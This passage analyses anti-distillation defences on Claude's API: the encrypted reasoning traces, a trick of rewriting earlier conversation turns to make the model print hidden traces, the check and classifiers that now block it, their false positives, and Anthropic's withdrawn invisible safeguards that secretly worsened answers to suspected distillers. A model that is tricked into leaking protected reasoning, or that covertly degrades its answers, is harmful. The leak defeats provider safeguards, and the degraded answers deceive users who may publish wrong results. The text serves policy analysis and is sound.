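One method concerns the reasoning traces that Claude's API sends to software in encrypted form. The software sends the trace back with its next message so that the model can continue from it. Distillers found that they could get Claude to print the hidden trace by rewriting the earlier part of the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now returns an error if the earlier part has been changed. This check applies to accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on several models, and to every API account on the two newest.

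Honest developers also rewrite earlier messages. Their programs shorten a long conversation to save money, or add a new tool halfway through a task. These developers now have to change their software or let the API drop the trace. Dropping it can make the model write many more tokens, which the developer has to pay for.

Anthropic has also trained classifiers to block attempts to extract traces. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, these classifiers wrongly flag less than 0.1% of what they check. If that is a share of honest requests, up to 1,000 in every million could be flagged by mistake. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for blocked requests, so some honest customers pay for a refusal. The company says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning distillers away, which may help explain why providers didn't turn them away sooner.

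The 90 to 99 percent figure is less decisive than it sounds, partly because Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. Even a 99% cut in the 151 million exchanges it attributed to Alibaba would leave 1.5 million, ten times what it attributed to DeepSeek in February. Student models can also learn from less than the full trace. 许 reports a test in which students trained on Claude's full traces scored 80.4% on a set of programming problems, while those trained only on summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the traces left much of the benefit intact. Distillers can also turn to a less protected model, as Moonshot AI reportedly did.

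Still, mistakes made by these defences are much easier to correct than mistaken sanctions. A customer whose request is wrongly flagged can rephrase it in a minute, while a company wrongly placed under blocking sanctions may wait years for a hearing.

That advantage disappears if the provider secretly worsens its answers to suspected distillers, as the three agencies advise. Anthropic tried something similar in June 2026, when it released Fable 5 with invisible safeguards against people who used it to develop competing models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A day later he quoted its apology, in which Anthropic called the choice "the wrong tradeoff" and said that users should be able to see the safeguards. An honest researcher who unknowingly gets a worsened answer may publish a wrong result. Distillers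 are more likely to notice, since the agencies report that Chinese companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.
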